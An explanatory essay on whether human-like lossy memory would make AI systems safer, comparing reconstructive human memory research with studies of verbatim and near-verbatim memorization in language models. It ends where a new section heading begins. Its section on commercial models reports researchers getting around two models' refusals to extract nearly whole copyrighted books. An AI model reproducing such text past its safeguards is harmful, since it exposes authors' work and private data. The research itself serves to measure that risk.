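# Whether human-like, lossy memory would make AI systems safer or less trustworthy

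## How people remember, and where a language model keeps information

Lossy memory keeps less information than it receives, so nobody can fully recover the original from it. Human memory works this way. People forget the exact wording of what they read within minutes, but they remember the meaning and reconstruct the rest when asked. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, also keeps most of its training text only approximately, but it keeps some passages word for word.

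A person who has read a page once cannot recite it but can say what it was about. The same is usually true of a language model whose training text contained the page once. But if the training text contained it hundreds of times, as happens with famous speeches and standard software licences, the model may recite it from start to finish.

A language model does harm when it recites someone's medical record or a copyrighted chapter, and a model that forgot wording the way people do would have less to reveal. But people fill the gaps in their memory, sometimes wrongly and mostly without noticing. An AI system that forgot more might therefore reveal less private or copyrighted text but also say more false things. How bad the added falsehoods would be depends on how this gap-filling works, which psychologists have studied since the 1910s.

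### Retelling "The War of the Ghosts"

Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, published the best-known experiment in *Remembering* (1932, reissued in 1995). He used a Native American folk tale in which two young men hunting seals meet warriors in a canoe. One of the men joins the warriors for a battle upriver, hears them say he is wounded, feels nothing, and concludes that the warriors are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

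Bartlett wanted a story whose logic would seem odd to educated English readers. People in Cambridge read it twice at normal speed and wrote it out about 15 minutes later, then again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years (Wagoner, 2015, *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*). Accurate versions were rare. The largest changes came in the first retelling, which set the form for the later ones, and details kept dropping away after that. Seal hunting became fishing, canoes became boats, and the place names changed and then vanished. One reader decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the story more sensible to him.

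DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* page reprints a version from 20 hours after the reading. In it, one young man declines to go "on the ground of family ties", and a cry goes up during the battle that the *enemy* are ghosts. It keeps the plot and the black thing, but it reads like an English adventure story and gets the central point wrong.

Bartlett proposed that readers keep a general impression and a few striking details, and build a story around them from what they already know. He called that organized prior knowledge a schema. Psychologists call this kind of recall reconstructive memory, because it rebuilds a text or event from fragments, gist and general knowledge instead of replaying a stored copy. Some of his readers could report the moment they made sense of a puzzling detail, while others replaced seals with fish without realizing it. In a separate experiment, 20 people described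 pictures of soldiers' faces from memory. Those who relied on mental images were more confident in their answers than those who relied on words, because the images were vivid, but they were no more accurate.

Bartlett reported cases and trends, with little of the counting and controlled comparison that psychologists now expect. Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, observed that nobody had successfully repeated the study. They followed his procedure closely, with tests after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and found the growing errors he had described. The effect is real, but how widely it applies is less clear. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that textbooks, and Bartlett's own summaries, turned "often rebuilt" into "always unreliable". His book also describes a Swazi herdsman who could recall old cattle sales in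 exact detail, and a woman who produced two of the story's proper names ten years after reading it. On their reading, people recall material more or less intact when it fits their existing schema and distort it when it doesn't, as with the story Bartlett chose. He also noted that frequent retelling quickly fixes the form of what is recalled, while long gaps let it keep changing almost indefinitely.

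### Broken glass

Bartlett's readers supplied the false details themselves, but later research showed that a questioner can also supply them. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, varying only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, and those who read "contacted" estimated 31.8, with "collided", "bumped" and "hit" in between. The true speed had little effect on the estimates. For four staged crashes at 20, 30, 40 and 40 miles per hour, the average estimates were 37.7, 36.2, 39.7 and 36.1.

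The verb might have changed the students' answers without changing their memories. A student torn between 30 and 40 could simply say 40 after hearing "smashed". Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to test this. They showed 150 students a film of a crash, asked 50 of them the "smashed" question and 50 the "hit" question, and asked the remaining 50 nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass, though there was none in the film. In the "smashed" group 16 of 50 said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group without a speed question. Among students who had given similar speed estimates, the verb still made a difference of about 12 percentage points in how many reported seeing glass.

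Two thirds of the "smashed" group answered correctly, and a few people imagined glass without prompting, so the verb had a modest effect, accounting for about ten extra false reports among fifty people. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 1,242 people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian, and again found that misleading information after the event made answers less accurate, including when people only had to choose between two options.

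Loftus and Palmer proposed that what a person sees and what they hear afterwards merge into one memory, so the person can no longer tell which details came from which source. Psychologists still disagree about what happens to the original memory. *Time in mind* reviews three accounts: the misleading detail may overwrite the original, both may survive with the newer one easier to recall, or the person may remember both and confuse where each came from. The disagreement matters in practice because nobody can restore an overwritten memory, but better tracking of sources (source monitoring) could in principle sort out a confused one.

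### A word that nobody showed

The Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, named after the three psychologists who developed it, produces false memories without a film or a misleading question. An experimenter presents a list of up to 15 words, such as *bed, rest, nap, peace*, that all relate to a missing word, here *sleep*. *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (Patihis, Frenda and colleagues, 2013) gives typical figures for what happens a few minutes later. About 61 percent of people write down the missing word when they recall the list, and about 80 percent pick it out as a word they saw, compared with around 20 percent for absent words unrelated to the list. *Norms for word lists that create false memories* (Stadler, Roediger and McDermott) tested 36 lists and found large differences in how often they produced the effect.

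These errors feel like memories rather than guesses. When asked whether they recall the moment they saw a word or just find it familiar, people report recalling that moment about as often for the missing word as for words they actually saw. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* calls this "phantom recollection". Warning people about these errors does not eliminate them, according to *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*.

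The psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory, which explains the pattern with two kinds of memory trace. In this account, a person who reads the list forms verbatim traces of the particular words and gist traces of what the words have in common, and the verbatim traces fade faster. *Sleep* seems familiar because it matches the gist of the list, and the person can rule it out only with a good enough verbatim trace.

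The theory predicts that true memories should fade faster than false ones, which would be odd on most other views. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) report that correct recall of the lists does decline with delay, while recall of the missing word stays high or even rises. Patients with amnesia falsely recognize related pictures less often than healthy people, as one would expect if their illness has damaged the gist too. A rival explanation is that each word on the list activates the missing one during learning, and the person later fails to check where the activation came from. The two accounts are hard to distinguish.

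The theory implies that a machine that forgets a page entirely has little to build a falsehood from, while one that loses the wording but keeps the gist is at greater risk of producing falsehoods. This is awkward for advocates of human-like memory, who usually want a machine to keep the gist and lose the wording.

### Remembering more and being wrong as often

If false memories came simply from having too little memory, people with extraordinary memories should be immune. Patihis and colleagues tested this on 20 people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can say what happened on almost any day of their lives since childhood. In earlier tests, they were right about 97 percent of the details that researchers could check. To qualify, they had to score at least 50 percent on a quiz about the dates of public events, where ordinary people average under 13 percent, and at least 65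 percent on a quiz about ten random dates, where ordinary people average 11 percent. The comparison group was 38 people of the same ages and sexes.

On the word lists, the superior group falsely recognized 70.3 percent of the missing words and the ordinary group 70.8 percent. In a version of Loftus's procedure, participants read an account of a slideshow that contained six false details. The superior group accepted an average of 2.65 of them and the ordinary group 1.92, but the gap was no longer significant once Patihis and colleagues allowed for how readily each person becomes absorbed in stories and fantasies. No footage exists of the crash of United 93 on September 11, 2001, but 20 percent of the superior group and 29 percent of the ordinary group said they had seen it.

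With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points either way on the word lists, so the groups may be less alike than the near-identical figures suggest. The tests also mostly didn't cover these people's own daily lives, which is where their memory excels. The study does establish that their rates of false memory are far from zero. They recognized more of the words that were on the lists than the other group did, 76.6 percent against 64.8, but retaining more of the list did not protect them from falsely recognizing the missing word.

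Retaining a lot is thus different from reporting accurately. If an event has *N* details and a witness makes *R* statements about it, of which *C* are true, retention is *C*/*N* and accuracy is *C*/*R*. For an event with 20 details, a witness who makes 8 statements, all true, scores 40 percent on retention and 100 percent on accuracy. One who makes 20 statements, 14 of them true, scores 70 percent on both. Koriat, Goldsmith and Pansky (2000) trace the practice of judging memory by its fit with what happened, rather than by the number of items recovered, back to Bartlett among others. The witness has some control over *R*. Saying "I don't know", which AI researchers call abstention, raises accuracy without improving memory, provided the witness can tell which statements are shaky.

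In *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026) gave a large sample of people the word lists and several tests of memory for distinguishing detail. People who remembered more of this detail recalled more true words and fewer false ones. This fits fuzzy-trace theory and suggests that detail helps against false memories when it is precise enough to rule out something plausible but false.

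### What training leaves in a model's weights

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and computes again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that start out random and that training then adjusts. During training the program runs through an enormous body of text, and at each position it compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is

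*L* = −log *p*(actual next token | preceding tokens).

If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 it is 0.11. The program then shifts every weight *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the loss,

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* is a small step size, and moves on. After trillions of tokens the model predicts text well. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which changes the same weights.

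Training stores what the model learns in a shared set of weights, rather than storing each page separately. Learning a sentence's grammar lowers the loss, as does learning the fact it states or its exact wording, so all of these end up mixed together in the same weights. The weights also don't have room for all the training text. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes a token, the text took up 60 terabytes, nearly 4,000 times as much. Even with excellent compression, the model can't hold most of that text verbatim, though it can hold particular passages.

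A model's parametric memory is the information stored in its weights. The nearest human counterpart is semantic memory, the psychologist Endel Tulving's term for general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. He distinguished it from episodic memory, which is memory of particular events a person took part in. Most people know that Paris is the capital without remembering when they learned it, and a model's weights likewise hold the fact without a dated record of the documents it came from.

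*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* extends the comparison by testing a language model on "The War of the Ghosts". The experimenters stored the story in compressed form, had the model Mistral 7B reconstruct it, and trained the model on its own reconstruction. When given the opening words, the trained model produced a version more distorted than the compressed one. This shows that a model's weights can distort a story much as Bartlett's readers did, but not that ordinary training has this effect, since the experimenters compressed the story themselves and trained the model on the result.

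The comparison with semantic memory also fails in other ways. A person's general knowledge changes with every conversation, while a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, however many people use it. People also seldom memorize whole pages of prose, while models can recite some passages, but this difference is partly due to repetition. Miner, Schurgin and Brady, in *Extremely High Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memories for Frequently Encountered Objects*, found that after repeated exposure people remember an object's color as precisely as they remember the color of a single item they saw one second earlier. Most experiments that make human memory look poor gave people one brief look, whereas the passages that models recite tend to be ones repeated many times in training.

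### The context window and external memory

The second place for information is the context window, the text the model receives with the current request, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has pasted in. It resembles working memory, which a person uses to hold a phone number while dialing it. Human working memory holds a handful of items for several seconds, while a current model's context window holds hundreds of thousands of tokens exactly, so the model can copy out a page that is in it. This may partly explain the finding in the title of one study of Bartlett-style retelling, *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. Some of what passes through a person's working memory also enters long-term memory, but when a session with a model ends, the weights are unchanged and the contents of the context window are gone unless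 another program has saved them.

External memory, the third place, stores information in files, databases or logs that a model reads from and that people can change without retraining it. Typically, a search program finds the relevant entries and copies them into the context window, where the model treats them like any other text. A log of an AI system's actions and inputs is more like a diary than like episodic memory, to which engineers often compare it. The log's words are the same at every reading, while a human memory may change between tellings. The log's owner can also correct or delete a single entry without changing the others. Anyone who obtains the file, however, gets an exact copy of its contents.

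A diary entry can also be wrong from the start. If a language model wrote the entry as a summary, it may have smoothed over details, as Bartlett's readers did when they retold the folk tale. Loftus's students had watched the film themselves, and most of them resisted the suggestion that it showed broken glass. A model that reads a false entry about its own past work usually has no other record to check it against.

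## Verbatim recall and approximate recall in language models

Whether a more forgetful model would be safer depends partly on how much text its weights retain word for word and what it writes when it can't recall the exact wording.

### How much a weight can hold

A model that has learned English can guess much of a sentence it never saw, which makes it hard to say how much of its training text it has stored. Morris and colleagues, in *How much can language models memorize?* (2025), got around this by training models on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have stored part of it. For a string *x* of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the amount stored, in bits, is

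*n* log₂ *V* − (−log₂ *p*(*x*)),

which is the number of bits needed to write the string down without the model, minus the number needed with the model's help. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights, and estimated that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per weight. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels, which gave about 0.8 bits per weight.

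At 3.6 bits per weight, the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier example can store 3.6 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion tokens of training text are nearly 17,000 times too big for that, leaving about 0.002 bits per token. If storing a passage exactly takes 3 bits per token, because the model can already partly predict the text from its general grasp of English, its whole capacity would cover about 10 billion tokens. That is only one in every 1,600 training tokens, but it is close to 100,000 novels the length of the first Harry Potter book. The model therefore can't store all its training text exactly, but it has plenty of room for any particular book.

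What a language model retains depends on its training objective. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, the Princeton researcher Henry Conklin compares a language model to a JPEG, which shrinks a photo from 25 megabytes to 3 by dropping fine variations in color that people hardly notice. A language model's training keeps whatever helps to predict the next token. The exact wording of a software licence is more useful for this than that of a page that appears once, because the licence appears many times in the training data.

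### A passage from *The Great Gatsby*

Researchers use the word "memorized" in several senses, and a passage can count as memorized in one sense but not another. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, for example, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested a passage from *The Great Gatsby* on Llama 1 13B, a Meta model whose training data included the novel. They gave the model the opening of the passage and compared what it wrote next with Fitzgerald's text.

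In the most common test, the model writes its most probable token at every step, and the passage counts as memorized only if the result matches exactly. The *Gatsby* passage fails because the model's output differs slightly from the book. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) calls this kind of memorization "discoverable" and reserves "extractable" for text that at least one prompt, of any kind, can bring out. The exact-match test requires a copy of the training text, which someone looking for a stranger's medical record wouldn't have. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) therefore treats discoverable memorization as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and what actual attacks recover as a loose lower bound.

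Chatbots usually pick tokens at random, in line with the model's probabilities, so the same prompt gives different text each time. A definition from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) allows for this. A passage counts if the model, given the opening, produces the exact continuation at least once in *n* tries with probability at least *p*. The chance of success in a single try is the product of the probabilities of the right tokens,

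*p_z* = *p*(*z*₁ | opening) · *p*(*z*₂ | opening, *z*₁) · … ,

and the number of tries needed, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) works out, is

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *p_z*).

For the *Gatsby* passage, *p_z* is 0.1431, or about one try in seven, so twenty tries give a 95 percent chance of getting the exact text at least once. Cooper and colleagues count any passage with *p_z* of at least 0.001, so this passage easily passes their test despite failing the first one. Even this low threshold requires the model to give the right tokens in a 50-token continuation an average probability of about 0.87 (geometric mean).

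A near-verbatim test also accepts small differences, measured by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. With up to five edits allowed, the probability for the *Gatsby* passage rises from 0.1431 to at least 0.716, and three tries are enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one match. The 0.716 figure is a minimum because there are too many variants to check them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token text in at most two places. Cooper and colleagues had a program follow the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then added up the probabilities of the finished ones that came within five edits.

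The counterfactual definition asks whether the model does better on a document because it saw that document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

mem(*x*) = (average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*),

where accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Working this out for *Gatsby* would mean training Llama again, many times, with and without the novel. The score would probably be low if experimenters removed only one copy, since the web has many others.

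Membership inference tests only whether a passage was in the training data. The survey *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a successful guess shows that the model retained something about an item, but not what it retained. A model that reproduces a long and distinctive passage must have trained on it or on a near-copy, but a model can train on a page and be unable to reproduce any of it.

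### Quotations, lists and rare documents

One published procedure searches for a prompt that makes a model output a given text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the text. This definition can be too generous. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" passes the test. But in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that, with Llama 2 13B, a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made at the 2026 NBA Finals also passed, even though he made it long after the model's training ended. The model very likely has memorized Gretzky's line, but passing this test doesn't establish that. The line would also score close to zero on the counterfactual measure, because deleting one web page that quotes it would leave thousands of others.

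Predictable lists cause the same problem. A model that reads "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2" can continue with "25: 0xf3" and so on, even if no training document contained the list. The standard test counts this as verbatim memorization. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) call it reconstruction in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, by analogy with human memory. Unlike Bartlett's folk tale, a list of consecutive numbers has only one sensible continuation, so the model reconstructs it accurately.

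Rare documents show the opposite pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections of web text, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. They scored each document by how much more accurately models trained on it predicted its tokens than models trained without it. An announcement by the American Jewish Congress, all in capital letters, scored 0.65, a difference of 65 percentage points. A news report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, while formulaic articles about stock options, with many near-copies in the collection, scored under 0.04. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone could extract the document. A model that predicts nine tokens in ten correctly, with errors occurring at random, has about a 0.5 percent chance of getting 50 right in a row.

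Zhang and colleagues designed their counterfactual measure to detect episodic memory, because they wanted models to have only semantic memory. The measure suits privacy better than copyright. A private letter usually exists in one copy, so its score reflects what the model learned from that letter. But a bestseller can score near zero even when the model recites it, because there are thousands of copies.

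A longer match is better evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. The model correctly completed the next 10 tokens for 7.54 percent of the passages it had seen and 1.84 percent of those it hadn't, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the one supposedly unseen passage that matched turned out to be in the training data.

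They propose that every claim of memorization should include such a comparison. Given *N* passages that the model can't have seen, each with a score for how readily the model produces it, the test for a new passage *s* is

*p̂*(*s*) = (1 + number of unseen passages scoring at least as high as *s*) / (*N* + 1).

A small value means that the model produces almost no unseen text as readily as *s*, so predictability is a poor explanation for why it produces *s*. This inference is only as reliable as the match between the tested texts and the unseen ones. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a researcher testing the existing ones has to compare them with other authors' mysteries.

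### What makes a passage survive

Repetition in the training data is the most important factor in verbatim recall. Prashanth and colleagues studied every passage that the Pythia models, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, could continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. Most of these passages had at least six duplicates in the training data, and the ones in ordinary language were largely software licences, liturgy and standard text from web pages. A smaller group was neither predictable nor often repeated. Much of it was also legal or religious text, and the researchers suspect that the models had picked up small differences between versions of the same document.

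Larger models memorize more text, and a larger share of it is rare. Rare and unpredictable passages made up 4.5 percent of the memorized text in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights, and 11.3 percent in the largest, which has 12 billion. The share of predictable lists hardly grew, since even the small models could continue a list. Some of the extra capacity therefore went to memorizing text that appears only a few times, which is the kind that raises privacy concerns.

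Recency also affects recall. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability a model gives each training example with the example's place in the training order. Later examples tended to have higher probabilities. In all but six of more than 40 adapted versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, a link as strong as the one observed would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million times. The researchers call the effect palimpsestic, after parchment that scribes scraped and wrote over, because later examples weaken the traces of earlier ones. The pattern appears only across many examples, though, so an example's place in the training order is weak evidence of whether the model retained it.

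Because of these influences, how much a model memorizes varies widely from book to book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and wrote out nearly the whole book when given its first few words.

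### What exact matching misses

If a model changes a dash or modernizes a spelling, an exact-match test records no memorization, even though a writer whose work was copied, or a patient whose record was, would see no difference. Cooper and colleagues tested this on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data. The usual test, in which the model picks the most probable token at each step and must match the passage exactly, flagged 0.61 percent of them. Allowing for random choice of tokens raised this to 1.42 percent, and also allowing up to five edits raised it to 2.57 percent, over four times the first figure. The rate stayed close to zero on every version of the test for passages from after the model's training, so coincidental matches don't explain the increase.

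The gap between verbatim and approximate recall grows with the size of the model. In *The Great Gatsby*, 76 passages counted as extractable from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 only when the test allowed small edits. The 70-billion-weight version had 1,606 such passages, and 1,289 of those had no chance of coming out exactly. The differences were typically in spacing around a dash, spelling or minor points of syntax. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel. This memory is strictly lossy, since the exact original is gone, but it is far closer to a copy than to gist.

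A model's weights can also hold much more of a book than anyone could extract by prompting. Cooper and colleagues paired older books with books the same writers published after Llama 3.1 70B was trained. They counted a passage from the older book as memorized if the model was more likely to produce it than any passage from the newer one, leaving out quotations from older works. By this test, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. But many of the memorized passages had tiny probabilities. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 tries per passage, only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out verbatim, or 18.7 percent near-verbatim.

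Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call text extractably memorized only if it meets the threshold and can be extracted in a realistic number of tries. What counts as realistic can change, since a better search may find passages that repeated sampling would miss. The 12 to 19 percent figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know what the public can obtain from a model today. A developer who plans to publish the weights has reason to consider the 68.5 percent figure, because anyone could then search them by any method.

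### Books from commercial models

Companies train their commercial models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and often filter the output too, so results from open models might not carry over. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They used thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States, and chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. From each book, they supplied only a short piece of the opening. They compared everything the model wrote with the book and counted only near-verbatim runs of at least 100 words. Their score is the number of words in those runs divided by the number of words in the book, so it measures retention and ignores whatever else the model wrote.

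For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were as follows.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, but the experimenters had to get around the other two models' safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none could continue even its opening.

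The table doesn't reliably show which model memorizes most, because the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and further tests recovered more from it, so its low score partly reflects refusals. Most of the other combinations of book and model gave 10 percent or less, but that can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. Recovering the Harry Potter book cost about $2.44 with Gemini and $120 with Claude. There are better ways to pirate a published book, so the result matters more for private or unpublished text, which nobody can buy.

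When the models lost the exact text, they usually kept writing. GPT-4.1 produced no near-verbatim passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count, but its version still had a pale shape among the trees, a tall and gaunt enemy and a young knight named Ser Waymar, in sentences that the book doesn't contain. Ahmed and colleagues noticed this with all four models, which often kept a book's characters, plot and themes after losing its wording. They looked at only a few examples and didn't measure how common it was. Bartlett's readers did something similar with the folk tale. A reader without the book at hand could not tell which parts of a model's text were recalled and which were invented.

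### When models imitate human forgetting

Language models recall text in their context window much better than text from their training, and better than people do. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included repeating digits, retelling a story and finding routes on a memorized map. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated all 20 digits of the longest series. Wang and colleagues wanted models that could stand in for students or users, so they told the models to imitate people with limited memory. On most tasks, this instruction made little difference.

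When the instruction did lead to mistakes, the models made different ones from people. Of the models' wrong answers on the digit task, 87 percent had the right number of digits, compared with 55 percent of people's. For the series 6 7 2 6 0 8 2 7 4 9 9, a typical model answer was 6 7 2 6 8 8 2 7 4 9 9, with only the fifth digit wrong. People forget whole stretches and often give the wrong number of digits. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71.2 percent of the time, and the models 56.1 percent.

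These models could still see every digit, so the experiment tested how well they could imitate forgetting. Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which the model did lose information, because it wrote up to four short notes and then answered from the notes alone. Its scores came closer to people's, but its errors did not. It tended to drop the end of a series, answering 3 1 0 3 4 when the series was 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1, and after one wrong digit it got the next one wrong 94.1 percent of the time. Showing GPT-5.4 some people's answers made it more human-like on the same task but not on a different one, so it had learned to imitate those particular answers rather than a general way of forgetting.

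Language models already have lossy memory, but they don't forget as people do. People lose the wording of a text before the gist, while a model may retain one novel down to the punctuation and only the characters and plot of another. What it retains depends on how often the text appeared in training, how large the model is and, to a lesser degree, when it saw the text. Shrinking a model's memory in general would not make it human-like, because the much-copied passages it recites best would probably be among the last it lost.

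## Whether forgetting helps a system generalize

Some AI researchers think that a model that memorized less would reason better. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued this in October 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that people are bad at remembering detail, which forces them to look for patterns, while language models memorize so easily that they can recite a random string after training on it once or twice. In his view, this makes the models rely on stored cases and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. If he is right, a model that memorized less should also behave more predictably in new situations.

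Karpathy wants a model he calls a cognitive core, which would keep the methods of thinking and problem-solving but little of the knowledge. He guesses that a billion weights might be enough, compared with about a trillion in the leading models of the time. He would have it look up most facts but keep some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up could hardly think.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, also thinks that heavy memorization blocks abstraction, but he wants much larger models, not smaller ones. He proposes training a network with more than 10 trillion weights on only about 100 million words of varied text, while repeatedly raising and lowering the training step size. In his account, memorized answers require many weights to have nearly exact values, whereas a general rule works across a wide range of values. Large steps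 should therefore "catapult" the network out of a memorizing solution, and small steps should let it settle into a more general one. Gwern calls the proposal speculative. He also says that such a network would be safer as well as more capable, but the safety claim needs separate evidence.

### What people gain by forgetting

The psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), asked whether people forget the things they are unlikely to need. They went through two years of *New York Times* headlines, along with recordings of parents talking to children and the senders of one person's email. The longer a word had been absent from the headlines, the lower its odds of appearing the next day. The odds fell roughly as

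*A* · *t*⁻ᵇ,

where *t* is the number of days since the word last appeared and *A* and *b* are constants. If *b* were 0.5, a word last seen four days ago would have half the odds of one seen yesterday. The curve drops steeply and then flattens, and so do the curves that psychologists get when they test people's memory after longer and longer delays.

This is good evidence that forgetting is efficient, since it keeps the information a person is likely to need easy to recall, but it doesn't show that forgetting helps anyone find a pattern. A language model's recall depends mostly on repetition, which is a worse guide to what people will need. Software licences, for example, are repeated often in training text, but hardly anyone wants a model to recite one.

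In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017), Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued that memory exists to support good decisions, and that losing detail helps by weakening outdated information and by stopping an animal from treating the accidents of one event as a guide to the next. Someone who fell ill after eating oysters at a blue table should remember the oysters and forget the table. Part of their case comes from machine learning, where engineers often limit what a network can store so that it does better on new data. That part is therefore not independent evidence that AI systems should forget more. Gwern also objects that the most successful networks remember far more than people do.

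*The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968), by the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, describes Solomon Shereshevsky, a man who could not forget. Shereshevsky could repeat long tables of numbers years after seeing them, but he once memorized a table whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5, 3 4 5 6 and so on without noticing the pattern. He also had trouble with figures of speech, and he struggled to recognize faces because he remembered exactly how each one had looked before. But he was only one person, and he had strong synesthesia, so words and sounds set off vivid images and tastes, which could explain both his memory and his trouble with abstraction.

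Gwern also suggests that a photographic memory may have held back the originality of the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann is a poor example, because he helped found game theory and modern computing. Gwern mentions contrary evidence from experiments on spaced repetition, in which people review material at growing intervals. Those who memorize the material better also seem to generalize better.

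### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that small networks trained on arithmetic problems could switch from memorizing to following a rule long after training seemed to have finished. The networks soon got every training problem right but nearly every new one wrong. After far more training, they began to get the new ones right too, a change the researchers called grokking.

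Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30 percent of them. Training pushed down both the error and the size of the weights, roughly as if it were minimizing

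*L* + *λ* · (sum of the squared weights),

where *L* is the loss on the training pairs and *λ* sets how heavily large weights count against the network.

In about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized the answers to about 3,800 sums and was useless on the rest. Over the next 8,000 passes, it slowly built a method that works for any pair of numbers by representing each number as an angle, as on a clock face, and combining the angles. Its answers to new problems stayed mostly wrong during this time because the memorized answers still interfered. Storing the memorized answers required large weights, and once the new method gave the same results, storing them no longer reduced the error. The penalty on large weights gradually removed them, and accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

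The network learned the rule before it lost the stored training answers, which the rule had made unnecessary. The penalty on large weights pushed it toward the rule, which supports Karpathy and Gwern, but only because the sums follow a rule. The capital of France doesn't follow from the capital of Spain, so a penalty strong enough to remove a table of capitals would leave the network unable to name them.

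Gwern acknowledges that nobody could afford to train a full-size language model until it groks this way, because it would have to memorize all its training text and then keep training long afterwards. Unlike Nanda's network, ordinary language models can't store most of their training text, which already pushes them to find patterns in it.

### Sums and capital cities

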